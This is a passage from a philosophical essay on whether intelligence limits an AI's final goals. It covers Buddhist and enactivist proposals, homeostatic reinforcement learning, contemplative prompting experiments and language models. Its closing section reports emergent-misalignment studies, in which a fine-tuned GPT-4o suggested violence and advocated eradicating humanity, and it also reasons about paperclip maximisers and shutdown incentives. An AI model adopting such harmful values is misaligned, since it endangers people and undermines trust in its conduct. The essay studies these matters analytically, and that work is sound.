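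The more the self can include, the less self-concern limits what an agent can want. If the self is the body, the claim that all concern is self-concern would greatly limit final goals, but it is very hard to believe of Sands. If the self can include a nation or a political cause, the claim may be true of him, but it no longer rules out dying for one. Like the Heideggerian version, this broader claim might still rule out a mind that didn't care about failing at anything, but not a mind with a strange goal.

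A paperclip maker could give the same reply. If it regards itself above all as a maker of paperclips, turning its own frame into paperclips could be its way of being true to itself. An enactivist might object that Sands's identity, unlike the machine's, grew out of the life of a vulnerable body. The two did come to have their concerns differently, but that doesn't explain why a mind with the right kind of history couldn't come to care about paperclips.

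## The bodhisattva: a proposal that greater intelligence means wider care

If a person's self can include a nation or a political cause, perhaps it could include everyone. In Mahāyāna Buddhism, a bodhisattva is someone who has vowed to reach complete awakening for the benefit of all sentient beings, wherever and whenever they live. In *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, Doctor, Witkowski and colleagues (2022) propose this vow as a design principle for intelligent systems. They think that caring about more makes a mind more capable, and suggest that artificial general intelligence might require radically widening what a system cares about.

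This would be a much more welcome limit on goals than self-concern, because a mind that became capable by caring about all sentient beings would presumably treat us well.

### Stress, care and the cognitive light cone

Doctor and colleagues define stress as the gap between a system's current state and the state that would be best for it. A bacterium short of sugar is under stress in this sense, whether or not it feels anything. They think "stress" is a good translation of *duḥkha*, the Sanskrit word usually translated as "suffering". They define care as concern to relieve stress, and intelligence as the capacity to find and pursue ways of relieving it.

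The cognitive light cone is the reach in space and time of the largest goals a system can pursue. (The name comes from physics, where an event's future light cone contains everything that light from the event could reach.) A bacterium, with a little memory and ability to predict, can work to change the sugar level around it. A dog has a wider range, but it probably can't care about something that will happen 100 miles away in two months. People can work towards things that will happen after they die. Because the measure doesn't refer to brains or evolution, researchers can use it to compare an octopus with a robot, or with the small swimming organisms that biologists have made from frog skin cells.

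What a system cares about may differ from what it can bring about, so the paper uses a second cone for the states the system can physically reach. A chess player who has lost the queen and both rooks may still hope for a checkmate that needs those pieces. The same player may never consider an available winning line because it lies too many moves ahead.

### Why would a vow make anyone more intelligent?

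A new bodhisattva promises to seek knowledge of all things to help every being. Doctor and colleagues imagine someone who, before taking the vow, was already planning space travel for distant generations. Her concerns were vast but finite, and the vow removes the limit. Her physical abilities stay the same, and the authors admit she probably won't notice any change at the ceremony. But Buddhist tradition calls this first commitment "the root of omniscience", and the authors think their framework can explain why.

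Their explanation starts from the sensors that an organism uses to regulate itself. If some of these turn outwards, so that another creature's stress also prompts the organism to act, it has more to keep track of and more problems to solve. This expands its goals and, on this account, its intelligence.

The authors compare the bodhisattva with people who make other limitless vows. Someone who vows only to know everything has no drive to change anything, which they suspect would make the search for knowledge passive. Someone who vows to subjugate everyone for his own pleasure has to satisfy only himself, and his desires are limited and fairly predictable, whereas the bodhisattva has to discover what endlessly many different beings need.

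They also think the vow helps a mind keep going. A more intelligent mind notices more problems, so it never reaches a point where it can rest. A mind that expected to finish might become discouraged, but the bodhisattva has gladly accepted an endless task.

Some of this is plausible. A doctor who wants all her patients to recover has more reason to keep learning than one who wants to get home by six. But an endless task, such as calculating all the digits of pi, need not be kind.

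### From wide care to kindness

The argument that intelligent minds will be benevolent seems to go like this:

1. An agent's intelligence grows with the reach of what it cares about.
2. An agent that cares about relieving other beings' stress has a wider reach than one that cares only about its own.
3. So caring about other beings makes an agent more intelligent.
4. So highly intelligent agents care about other beings.

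The last step doesn't follow. Even if caring about others extends one's reach, other things might extend it too, just as people can become strong without rowing. The conclusion would follow if caring about others were the only way to extend one's reach far enough, and Doctor and colleagues come close to saying this when they hypothesise that general intelligence requires care.

But a paperclip maximiser's goals also reach across the universe. Its stress is the gap between how many paperclips exist and how many could exist, and it works tirelessly to close that gap. The paper's account of machine learning allows for this, because it treats negative reward as the equivalent of stress, and engineers can choose what to reward. By these definitions, the maximiser cares on an enormous scale, although it doesn't care for anybody.

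A simple formula separates the reach of a goal from its content. Let *S<sub>j</sub>* be the stress of being *j*, and suppose that an agent tries to make the following total as small as possible:

*L* = Σ<sub>*j*</sub> *w<sub>j</sub>* × *S<sub>j</sub>*

The weight *w<sub>j</sub>* represents how much the agent minds that being's stress. A bodhisattva gives every being a weight of, say, 1. An agent that gave every being −1 would try to make everyone as miserable as possible. Both agents have to keep track of every being in the universe, so their goals have the same reach.

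Doctor and colleagues consider a mind rather like the second one, that of Māra, the evil deity in Buddhist scripture who tried to distract the Buddha on the eve of his awakening. They picture him as wanting nothing for himself, only to keep every being from awakening. They accept that his concern reaches further than ordinary selfishness, but argue that he only wants to keep things as they are, which involves less measuring and changing than the bodhisattva's open-ended work.

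Keeping things as they are can be very demanding when others are trying to change them. A prison governor has to think of every way out, because a prisoner needs to find only one. If Māra went further and looked for the misery that would hurt each being most, he would need to know as much about them as the bodhisattva does.

The paper makes a similar point about a wish to destroy everything, whose end state is easy to imagine. The same point could apply to a universe full of paperclips. But a goal can be easy to describe and hard to achieve. Fermat's last theorem fits on one line, and mathematicians took more than 350 years to prove it.

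The first premise also has a problem, because Doctor and colleagues describe the light cone in two ways. Sometimes it covers only the goals a system can pursue. A vow then does little to enlarge it straight away, because the person doesn't immediately gain any new abilities. At other times it covers whatever the system cares about, however far out of reach. The vow then makes the light cone infinite at once, but its size is no longer a good guide to intelligence, because a six-year-old can sincerely promise to save everyone in the universe.

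A defender of the proposal could reply that the vow only begins a process in which ability gradually grows to match concern. That may well happen in some people, but it would support only the claim that greater intelligence and wider care tend to go together.

### If the self has no fixed boundary

Doctor and colleagues have a better answer, which depends on their view of the self. Their main biological example is the gap junction, a channel that lets molecules pass directly from the inside of one cell to another. When an injury causes a surge of calcium in one cell, the calcium spreads to neighbouring cells. Nothing about the calcium indicates which cell it came from, so a connected cell can't distinguish its neighbour's injury from its own. It also can't harm its neighbour without being affected itself within seconds.

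On this account, the cells cooperate without becoming less selfish, because the self that each cell serves has grown. Together the cells can pursue goals that no single cell could represent, such as building a hand with the right number of fingers.

Buddhist philosophers reach a related conclusion by arguing that no single, lasting self exists, only a changing collection of processes that we mistake for one. Someone who fully understood this would see no reason to give her own welfare special attention. According to the Mahāyāna texts, she would then care about everyone as naturally as she once cared about herself.

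This suggests a way to repair the argument. Suppose enactivists are right that every capable mind starts out with concern for itself. If a sufficiently intelligent mind then discovers that the boundary around itself is only a convenient fiction, it has no reason to limit its concern to what lies inside. Because that concern began as concern for the mind's own welfare, extending it to others would mean caring about their welfare, not just having goals of wider scope. The repaired argument is partly constitutive, since a mind needs self-concern to become intelligent, and partly rationalist, since insight then improves its goals.

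The example of cells gives the proposal little support. Cells cooperate because they share their injuries, and nothing similar connects a superintelligence to the people whose wire it wants. A larger self can also still harm those outside it. A lion's cells cooperate almost perfectly, but the lion still kills zebras. Selves can also shrink. The paper describes cancer as what happens when cells lose their connections and go back to treating the rest of the body as their environment.

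The Buddhist part of the argument also has a gap. If I have no special reason to attend to my own pain, I could treat all beings equally by caring about everyone's pain or by caring about nobody's. The Indian monk Śāntideva argued in about the eighth century that since pain has no real owner, we should prevent it simply because it is pain. But this assumes that pain is worth preventing, and a mind that never cared about its own pain has no such concern to extend to others. Buddhist teachers warn of people who understand the teaching about the self without becoming compassionate.

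A paperclip maximiser could accept the teaching that it has no lasting self and still have no reason to stop, if it values its survival only as a means to making paperclips. In the paper's account, a self grows and shrinks with the scale of its goals, so the maximiser's self would already be about as large as the universe.

Doctor and colleagues also say that goals disappear if care extends over every possible state. They avoid this result for the new bodhisattva by keeping her physical cone finite. But a being with goals must prefer some states to others, and removing the boundary around the self doesn't determine which ones.

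### Telling a language model to care

Researchers who build on this proposal have tried adding Buddhist ideas to language models' prompts, an approach they call "contemplative AI". In a pilot experiment reported in 2025, they gave OpenAI's GPT-4o 100 requests from AILuminate, a benchmark designed to draw out harmful answers, under seven conditions. One condition left the requests unchanged, and the other six added instructions based on contemplative principles. The instruction about boundless care, for example, told the model to put the relief of suffering first and to treat any being's suffering as a sign that the model was going wrong.

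GPT-4o also marked the answers, giving each a safety score out of 100.

| What the researchers added to the request | Mean score | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 59.4 | – |
| Treat all beliefs and goals as provisional | 64.7 | 5.2 |
| First write down possible biases and mistaken beliefs | 68.9 | 9.4 |
| Watch your own reasoning for bias and harmful impulses | 69.4 | 10.0 |
| Remember that self and others are not really separate | 71.3 | 11.8 |
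| Care for all beings without limit | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| A combination of these principles | 74.7 | 15.3 |

The smallest gain could easily have been due to chance, but the others were statistically significant. The combined prompt had an effect size of 0.96 (Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of scores), which researchers usually count as large.

However, the scoring favoured the new prompts. Wisdom, empathy and constructive guidance made up 40 per cent of the mark, so a model told to be compassionate could gain points by sounding compassionate. One request was for the easiest way to attack somebody's moral character. Without extra instructions, GPT-4o suggested pointing to the person's unethical behaviour, and warned against doing so without good reason. With the combined prompt, it recommended respectful dialogue. The second answer may be better,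 but giving it doesn't require more intelligence.

The researchers report a much larger effect, with *d* above 7, on cooperation and joint rewards in the prisoner's dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. An effect this large implies very consistent behaviour under each prompt. Two cooperation rates can't differ by more than 100 percentage points, so a *d* of 7 means that the typical spread within each prompt was at most about 14 points.

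The software project *contemplative agent rules* includes results from an informal rerun in which a small Qwen model played 20 rounds against each of six opponents. The researchers' prompt raised the model's cooperation rate from 62.5 to 91.7 per cent, but its total score rose only from 275 to 281. The percentages imply that the model cooperated while its opponent betrayed it in 21 rounds, up from 9. This is one unreviewed test, so it doesn't establish much.

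Even a flawless experiment of this kind couldn't show that intelligence requires care, and the researchers were trying to make the model safer, not to show this. GPT-4o already had its abilities before the compassion prompt, which changed how it used them. Evidence that care is necessary would have to show that systems without it can't do certain things, but this experiment compared the same model with and without the extra instructions.

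People can also prompt a model to be selfish. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) examine whether GPT models can act on prompts to be selfish or competitive in economic games, as well as prompts to be altruistic or cooperative. To the extent that one model can follow all of these, it is a small example of the same intelligence serving different goals.

To test Doctor and colleagues' proposal more fairly, researchers could train several systems that differ only in how widely they care, then give them unfamiliar problems unrelated to kindness. They should also include a system with Māra's goals. Otherwise, if the bodhisattva did well, the reason might be how widely it cared rather than its benevolence.

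## Machines built to keep themselves within limits

To compare machines that care about different things, researchers first need to build one that cares about something. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) propose doing this with homeostasis, the process by which a living body keeps internal states such as temperature and blood sugar within the range it can survive. They object that the common definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals leaves open whose goals they are. They argue that an intelligent agent in an unpredictable world should have its own goal of preserving itself.

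An ordinary robot is hard and sturdy, so most of what happens to it makes no difference until it breaks. Man and Damasio would use soft materials, which are easier to damage but can carry sensors all over the robot's body. The robot would also learn to combine information from its senses. It could then detect a problem in time to act. Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* describes feelings as signals that something needs repair, and such signals would be useful to these robots.

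Man and Damasio predict that these machines would have equivalents of feelings, which would be hard to check, and that they would work better across a range of environments. The argument from relevance needs a claim like the second, because it implies that having something to lose makes a machine more capable, which experiments could disprove.

### Reward as a fall in need

In standard reinforcement learning, the designer decides what earns a reward. In *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, Keramati and Gutkin (2014) instead derive the reward from the state of the agent's body. Each internal variable has an ideal level, called its set point. The agent's drive is the distance between its present state and the set points, and its reward is how much the drive falls.

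Suppose the set point for energy is 100 and the agent's level is 80, so its drive is 20. A meal raises the level to 95. The drive falls to 5, and the reward is 15. A second meal of the same size would take the level to 110 and raise the drive from 5 to 10, for a reward of −5. A paperclip maximiser has no set point to overshoot, so it is rewarded for every extra paperclip.

For several variables, the full formula is

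*D* = (Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*p<sub>i</sub>* − *h<sub>i</sub>*|<sup>*n*</sup>)<sup>1/*m*</sup>

where *h<sub>i</sub>* is the level of variable *i* and *p<sub>i</sub>* is its set point. Keramati and Gutkin choose *n* > *m* > 1 because this matches several facts about animals. With *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, for instance, the same 15-unit meal has very different values in different states:

| State before the meal | Reward for the meal |
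| --- | --- |
| 20 units short of food, not thirsty | 375 |
| 40 units short of food, not thirsty | 975 |
| 20 units short of food, 40 units short of water | about 49 |

Food is worth more to a hungrier agent and much less to a desperately thirsty one. The formula therefore captures a little of what enactivists mean by relevance, because how much a thing matters depends on the condition of the whole body.

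An agent of this kind can also learn that something matters because of what it predicts. In earlier experiments, animals were given a signal and then an injection of alcohol each day. At first the alcohol lowered their body temperature, but over eight days this effect disappeared. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the signal without the alcohol, and the animals became warmer than normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance. Keramati and Gutkin's simulated agents learned to do the same when they could choose between warming up and doing nothing.

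Keramati and Gutkin also prove that an agent that seeks these rewards will keep its body stable, provided that it gives later rewards less weight. If each step into the future multiplies a reward by *γ*, a number between 0 and 1, the total reward is

Σ<sub>*t*≥0</sub> *γ<sup>t</sup>*(*D<sub>t</sub>* − *D*<sub>*t*+1</sub>) = *D*<sub>0</sub> − (1 − *γ*) Σ<sub>*t*≥1</sub> *γ*<sup>*t*−1</sup>*D<sub>t</sub>*

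The agent can't change its starting drive, *D*<sub>0</sub>, so it gets the most reward by making its later drives as small as possible. Without discounting (*γ* = 1), falls in drive can cancel earlier rises, so the total reward depends only on the first and last levels. An agent that nearly starved for a month and then had a good meal would score as well as one that ate every day.

### A set point for paperclips

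This proof holds whatever the variable measures. Suppose a machine's set point is 100 clips per hour and it is making 80. It repairs a jammed roller, output rises to 95, its drive falls from 20 to 5, and it receives a reward of 15. The roller is now relevant to the machine in the same way the meal was to the hungry agent. A designer could just as well choose a set point for grains of sand counted per hour, so the arbitrary goals that Bostrom's thesis allows are still possible as arbitrary set points.

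The machine would differ from a paperclip maximiser only in that it would slow down if it made 110 clips. But if its designer set the target at a trillion, it would be very close to a maximiser.

The usual reply is that real needs are not arbitrary. Yoshida and Man (2025) say in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* that homeostatic variables are fundamental to an agent's ability to survive and function. They also require the agent to be vulnerable, meaning that it becomes less able to look after itself as its condition worsens. A hungry animal is too weak to hunt well, but a machine that makes too few clips can still repair its rollers.

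This difference is real, but a designer could remove it. If the machine had to pay for its electricity by selling clips, a bad week would leave it with less power for repairs, and the next week would probably be worse. Its survival would then depend on its clip output. The enactivist could object that the machine now needs clips only to stay alive. That may be true, but the formula rewards it for approaching its clip target, not for staying alive.

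The formula doesn't even guarantee that an agent with ordinary needs will value its own existence. If the agent is at its set point, its starting drive is zero, so by the equation above its total future reward can't be more than zero. If somebody switches it off then, and the designer has attached no penalty to this, the total is exactly zero, so the agent loses nothing. If it expects any shortages later, it does slightly better by stopping now. A hungry agent may have a reason to continue, because it can still gain reward by eating. Designers can change this by adding a rule that counts death as a large and permanent departure from the set point.

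### Are agents with needs more capable?

Yoshida and Man took the idea for their experiments from brown capuchin monkeys, which will share food through a mesh with a monkey that has none. In their simplest simulation, only one of two agents has access to food, and at each step it either eats or passes food to its partner. A well-fed agent has a 10 per cent chance of becoming hungry at each step. The run ends if either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row.

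The agent with the food learned under four conditions. In the first, it regulated only its own energy. In the second, it could also see whether its partner was hungry. In the third, it couldn't see this, but half of its partner's drive counted towards its own:

*D* = *D*<sub>self</sub> + 0.5 × *D*<sub>partner</sub>

The fourth condition combined the second and third. The agent learned to keep its partner fed only in the third and fourth conditions, where the partner's hunger raised the agent's own drive, so seeing the hunger was not enough. The results were the same when the agent had to carry food along a row of five positions, and when both agents could move around a field.

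In a further version, the agent couldn't see its partner's energy directly. Each agent displayed an "expression", a set of five numbers that depended on its energy in the same way for both. By learning how its own expression went with its own energy, the agent could train a decoder and use it to read its partner. The results for the row of five positions were as follows, with ranges where the researchers tried two ways of presenting the expression:

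| What the agent had | Average steps survived, trained decoder | Average steps survived, untrained decoder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Its partner's expression, but no share in its partner's drive | 342–356 | 295–368 |
| A share in its partner's estimated drive only | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,625–2,812 | 1,125–1,182 |

Among agents with both, those that had learned to read expressions survived more than twice as long on average. For agents with no share in their partner's drive, learning to read expressions made almost no difference. This is a very small example of understanding without caring, which is how Bostrom's superintelligence can know what is right and ignore it. The researchers also chose the 0.5 in the formula, and with −0.5 the agent would have gained from its partner's hunger.

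However, every agent in these experiments had needs, so the results show that agents with different drives behave differently, but they can't show whether needs made the agents more capable. *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt in complex changing worlds* sounds more promising. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes each agent in that study as a group of sub-agents, each of which learns to meet one need and competes with the others over what the whole agent does. This resembles Heylighen's animal, whose fear can override its hunger. To find out whether having needs helps, researchers would have to compare such agents with agents that have none, not just with agents that organise their needs differently. Other studies, such as *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, use these methods for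 a different purpose, to explain how animals eat.

Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, come closer to testing competence. They trained neural networks to recognise handwritten digits, and let the digits a network was classifying speed up or slow down its learning. The relationship between images and labels also changed over time, so the networks had to keep revising what they had learned. Networks whose learning speed depended on the digits adapted better, and their advantage was greatest when the labels changed fastest. They also did better when the rate of change varied.

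This is some evidence for Man and Damasio's prediction, but the task is narrow, and it isn't clear that need explains the result. A network that learns faster after the labels change will probably do well, whatever causes the faster learning. An engineer could get a similar effect, without putting the network at any risk, by adding a rule that raises the learning rate after a run of mistakes. The researchers also chose how the digits would affect the network, and presumably could have chosen otherwise.

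An older experiment by Di Paolo better shows how self-regulation might help in unfamiliar situations. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, describe simulated robots that evolved to approach lights while keeping the activity of their artificial neurons within limits. Whenever a neuron became too active or not active enough, the strength of its incoming connections changed. Di Paolo then swapped the robots' left and right light sensors, which made them steer away from the light. This pushed neurons outside their limits, the connections changed, and some of the robots eventually began to approach lights again. They also recovered from other disruptions they had never met while evolving.

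The robots that recovered had no rule for dealing with swapped sensors, so their recovery looks like a modest gain in general competence. But Froese and Ziemke point out that the link between stable neurons and approaching lights is largely arbitrary. A robot's neurons could become stable again while it continued to avoid the light. Evolution happened to link stable neurons with approaching lights in these robots, and it could presumably have linked them with avoiding lights instead.

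A robot can also adapt without this kind of mechanism. Froese and Ziemke mention a robot by Izquierdo and Harvey that learned whether food lay in the warmer or colder direction, and changed its behaviour when this reversed, even though the connections in its controller never changed. Izquierdo and Harvey had selected their robots for this ability, so it is less impressive than recovering from something new. Still, these experiments give little reason to think broad competence depends on having needs. None of them compares machines with and without needs on a wide range of unfamiliar tasks.

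### A number is not an existence

This would not surprise Froese and Ziemke, who deny that such machines have needs at all. One of their examples is a robot with two inputs that its designer has labelled hunger and thirst. The inputs affect what the robot does, but in their view, saying that it wants a drink is only a metaphor. Another example is an imaginary robot that has to keep moving around a table without falling off. An experimenter could add a rule that it must stay on the left half and count it as failing whenever it crossed the middle, but crossing would make no difference to the robot.

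They could therefore accept that energy can be replaced with clips per hour and draw the opposite conclusion. They would say the replacement is easy because the machine never needed the original variable, whereas a bacterium's need for energy can't be changed by resetting a variable.

On their account, these robots lack the precariousness of an organism, whose way of existing they call "being by doing". A robot with a flat battery sits idle until someone charges it. Even EcoBot-II, which gets its electricity from microbes that digest raw organic matter, does not meet their standard, because the robot doesn't produce itself, though its microbes keep themselves alive.

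Froese and Ziemke admit in a footnote that an organism's precarious existence doesn't strictly entail that things are meaningful to it. They ask readers to judge the claim by how coherent the resulting theory is. Their main aim is to understand living minds, and they say that present robots' lack of genuine agency might not matter for engineering. If so, a capable machine could be like Enoch's shmagent, which lacks real agency but may be just as effective.

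Froese and Ziemke expect practical benefits from machines that produce themselves. Ordinary homeostasis protects only the variables it regulates. A thermostat can keep a room at 18 degrees, but it does nothing to stop someone from tampering with it. A cell regulates its own organisation, including the parts that do the regulating, so Froese and Ziemke think a machine organised the same way would be robust as a whole.

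Nobody could build such a machine in the usual way, because an agent that a designer specifies directly gets its identity from the designer. Froese and Ziemke think that artificial evolution has the same problem, since somebody has to specify what is to evolve. They conclude that engineers would have to create an environment in which an agent could form itself. *The Problem of Meaning* notes that this has proved difficult. *Sensory–Motor Loop Adaptation in Boolean Network Robots* has the more limited aim of letting simulated robots determine what is beneficial to them, without the experimenters explicitly designing it.

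If a machine had to form itself to become highly intelligent, engineers might have little control over its final goals. But an agent that nobody designed could still have very strange goals.

### What would tell them apart?

To find out whether real vulnerability makes a machine more capable, researchers could build two robots with the same sensors, learning method and training. The first would become weaker and clumsier if it failed to maintain itself. The second would have a gauge that showed the same figures and produced the same rewards, but a hidden power supply would keep it working perfectly whatever the gauge showed. Researchers would then give both robots unfamiliar tasks unrelated to staying charged.

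If the first robot did much better, that would be some reason to think that real vulnerability helps a mind find what is relevant. If both robots did equally well, a regulated number would seem to be enough. The researchers would have to give both robots the same amount of practice, because the first might spend much of its training too weak to move. They should also repeat the test with clips per hour in place of energy. If the clip-making robots were just as good at the new tasks, competence would not depend on having needs like an organism's.

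Froese and Ziemke could object that the first robot still doesn't produce itself. Their claim about robustness could also be tested by damaging the regulating mechanism itself in ways the machine wasn't prepared for. If they are right, a self-producing machine should recover more often than one with ordinary homeostasis. But the comparison should include a conventional machine with spare parts and a program for diagnosing faults. If this machine recovered just as well, the benefit would come from self-repair, which a machine can have whatever its final goal is. Even if only the self-producing machine recovered, that would show that it was hard to destroy, but not that it was good at chemistry or planning.

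### Making AI the same kind of being as us

Michael Cannon, who also wrote about orthogonality with Müller, suggests using the enactive theory to make AI safe. His paper *An Enactive Approach to Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* starts from the fear that an AI told to solve climate change might do so by getting rid of humans. Cannon thinks such a machine would have solved the problem as stated without grasping the relevant problem.

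Most researchers try to prevent this by stating the goal better. Stuart Russell, for example, proposes machines that start out uncertain about what people want and learn it from what people do. Cannon thinks this is still an attempt to define the right problem for the machine, only at one remove. It might make the machine cautious, but it doesn't guarantee that the machine will ever understand what matters to us. He would rather build a machine for which the same things are relevant from the start, and gives two arguments for this. The first is:

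1. What an entity values depends on what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it depends on what kind of being it is.
3. So what it values depends on what kind of being it is.

The second argument builds on this conclusion:

1. What an entity values depends on what kind of being it is.
2. Beings of a similar kind will share values.
3. So if AI systems and humans are similar kinds of being, they will share values.

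Cannon suggests making AI similar to us by giving it four features that enactivists think shape human minds. It would have a body, be part of a physical and social environment, extend its abilities with tools, and keep itself going, as living things must to survive.

The first argument is fairly plausible if "depends on" means "depends partly on". Creatures without lungs, for example, have little reason to value fresh air. But the second argument needs a stronger dependence, because if values also depend on upbringing, culture or chance, similar beings could have very different values. Cannon accepts that similarity guarantees nothing, observing that humans are very similar to one another compared with other creatures and have still built nuclear weapons that threaten their own existence. People with the same bodily needs also disagree about what to live and die for.

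Two beings can also come into conflict when they value exactly the same kind of thing. King Francis I of France is supposed to have said that he and the Emperor Charles V were in perfect agreement, because they both wanted Milan. If every living thing cares above all about its own survival, two similar beings become rivals when there is only enough food for one, because they are similar.

In Yoshida and Man's simulations, two agents had the same kind of energy and the same way of expressing it, so an agent could learn to read its partner by first learning to read itself. But it still let its partner starve unless the researchers had made its partner's hunger count towards its own drive. This fits Cannon's idea that similar beings are better at understanding what matters to each other, but it doesn't support the further claim that they will want the same outcome.

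Cannon's proposal requires only that AI systems that resemble us tend to share more of our values than other AI systems do. Designers could find this tendency useful even if it had many exceptions. The proposal does not need exclusion, the view that some final goals are impossible for capable minds, and the tendency is consistent with the orthogonality thesis. The proposal even assumes that a capable AI of a different kind could have values very unlike ours, since otherwise there would be no need to make it more like us.

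He also sees a possible trade-off. People want AI partly because it doesn't tire and can find solutions they would miss, and it may lose these advantages as it becomes more like a human. A machine that has to rest and look after its body will probably get less done.

Man and Damasio, by contrast, expect machines that look after themselves to work better. Both views could be right about different abilities. A vulnerable machine might adapt better to a new environment but be slower at checking a million documents. But if Cannon's trade-off holds for general intelligence as well as for stamina, it counts against the premise that only an agent with concerns of its own can pick out what is relevant. On that premise, making a machine more like a living thing should make it better at handling an open-ended world. If doing so makes the machine less capable instead, competing developers will have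 a reason to build the kind of AI least like us.

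## Language models: broad competence without a body to maintain

Language models seem broadly competent without being much like living things. They learn mostly by predicting the next word, or piece of a word, in enormous amounts of human writing. Developers then train them further on people's judgements of their answers. Heylighen observes that people can discuss practically any topic with them at length, and use them to analyse data or develop projects. With suitable tools, the strongest systems of 2026 can also complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person many hours.

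A language model does nothing to stay in existence. Heylighen points out that if the electricity failed, the model would stop and would take no steps to restore the power. The data centre's staff maintain the power and cooling, which play no part in the model's decisions. The model is inactive between requests, and it doesn't learn from its conversations because its developers freeze its internal settings after training.

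On the argument from relevance, only an agent with concerns of its own can pick out what matters in open-ended situations, and those concerns are at bottom concerns for itself. Language models seem to leave three possibilities:

- Their competence is not general.
- They have no concerns of their own, but borrow human concern through human writing.
- General competence doesn't require concern at all.

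If language models' competence isn't general, the argument is unaffected. There is some evidence that it isn't. Heylighen cites early results in which AI agents did significantly worse than people on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, had language models control agents that searched a grid for energy. Every model collected two to three times as much when it received its surroundings as coordinates as when it received them as a map drawn in text characters. Competence that depends so much on how the situation is described does look like Jaeger's mimicry in a small world. But people also do much better with some descriptions than others. For example, they find multiplication harder in Roman numerals than in Arabic ones. The claim that the models' competence isn't general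 also gets harder to defend as the range of tasks they can do grows, unless its defenders say beforehand which task would change their minds.

If language models rely on concerns borrowed from people and have none of their own, the argument that relevance requires caring has to change. At most, a capable mind would need somebody's concerns somewhere in its history. That might still limit its final goals, if nobody could change any of the borrowed concerns without making the mind less capable.

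If concern is unnecessary, the argument fails at its second premise and gives no reason to doubt the orthogonality thesis.

### Values that come with the words

Heylighen thinks language models borrow their standards of relevance from people. In his view, they escape the frame problem because they never evaluate every possible reply. They give more weight to the parts of a conversation that bear on what comes next, and select from a few plausible continuations. What is plausible depends on what people have written, which depends on what they value. If a model has to complete the sentence "Killing innocent people is", it will almost certainly select something like "wrong" rather than "a kind of motor sport", because hardly anyone writes the latter.

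Heylighen applies this to a request for a system that makes as many paperclips as possible. The model might suggest new materials and better machinery. But he says there would be zero probability that it would suggest human flesh as a raw material, even if it knew how to turn living tissue into paperclips, because nothing in its training would make that a plausible next step. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

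He rejects instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, for a similar reason. On his account, a model chooses each step because it is sensible and acceptable in the context, not just because it would in principle serve the final goal, so the model has no general tendency to collect power or remove obstacles. Natural selection hasn't given it a drive to dominate either. Developers and users keep the models that please them, which tends to make models flatter people rather than compete with them.

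Heylighen also notes that models' moral reasoning seems to improve along with their general reasoning. This is at most a tendency, and Dung's distinction applies to it, because a system can reason well about what it ought to do without any motive to do it.

One difficulty for Heylighen is that people also write about things they disapprove of, as in thrillers, confessions and histories of massacres. After the opening of a crime novel, a murder plan is a plausible continuation, and a model that couldn't write one would be worse at predicting text. So a model must learn what many different characters would say, including very unpleasant ones.

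A simple formula shows why this matters. Let *k* be the kind of character whose words the model is in effect continuing. The chance of a harmful answer is then

P(harmful) = Σ<sub>*k*</sub> P(*k*) × P(harmful | *k*)

Suppose there are just two characters, a helpful adviser who gives a harmful answer one time in a thousand and a villain who gives one 60 per cent of the time. If the villain has a weight of 1 per cent, about 0.7 per cent of answers will be harmful. If further training raises that weight to 40 per cent, about 24 per cent will be. Both characters can draw on the same knowledge of chemistry and law, so what the model knows needn't change.

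This description of a language model is simplified, but if it is roughly right, a small amount of training could greatly change a model's values while leaving its abilities much the same. This prediction conflicts with Heylighen's.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues further trained, or fine-tuned, GPT-4o on examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code. The model then began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) mentions that it suggested violence as a way to make quick money and advocated eradicating humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

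Betley's team also trained models on secure code and on insecure code presented as educational. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that neither had the effect. So the effect seems to depend on what the code suggests about whoever wrote it. Someone who slips unsafe code to an unsuspecting customer is untrustworthy in a way that a teacher who supplies it for a lesson is not.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) extended the work at OpenAI in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They found the effect after training GPT-4o on incorrect advice in any of eight subjects, from health to car maintenance, but not after training it on correct advice. It also appeared in models that had never had safety training, and in models trained only with a score that rewarded wrong answers. The researchers identified a pattern of activity inside GPT-4o they called a "toxic persona".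 Strengthening the pattern made the original model misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, measured how often emergent misalignment occurs in four smaller models. They trained each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, then asked it eight open-ended questions 30 times each. Between 17 and 35 per cent of the answers were coherent and misaligned. Models trained on good advice in the same subjects gave such answers at most 0.5 per cent of the time.

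They then searched a million web documents for text that activated the patterns responsible, and kept finding stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. This supports half of Heylighen's view, since the models' values do seem to come from human writing. But that writing also contains the values of villains.

### Did the models get less capable?

If values and knowledge were inseparable, as Heylighen believes, a model that acquired worse values should also lose ability. Domingues and colleagues trained eight models on each of 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and hostility to humans. They left out test questions on the subject a model had been trained on, since a model trained to give bad medical advice will obviously give more of it.

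They expressed each change as a share of the room there was for things to get worse. If *r* is the rate of a behaviour before training and *r′* is the rate afterwards, the shift is

Δ = (*r′* − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

For example, a rise from 20 to 60 per cent is half the possible rise, so Δ is 0.5. Ability was measured with tests of science knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions, and the frequency of coherent answers was also recorded.

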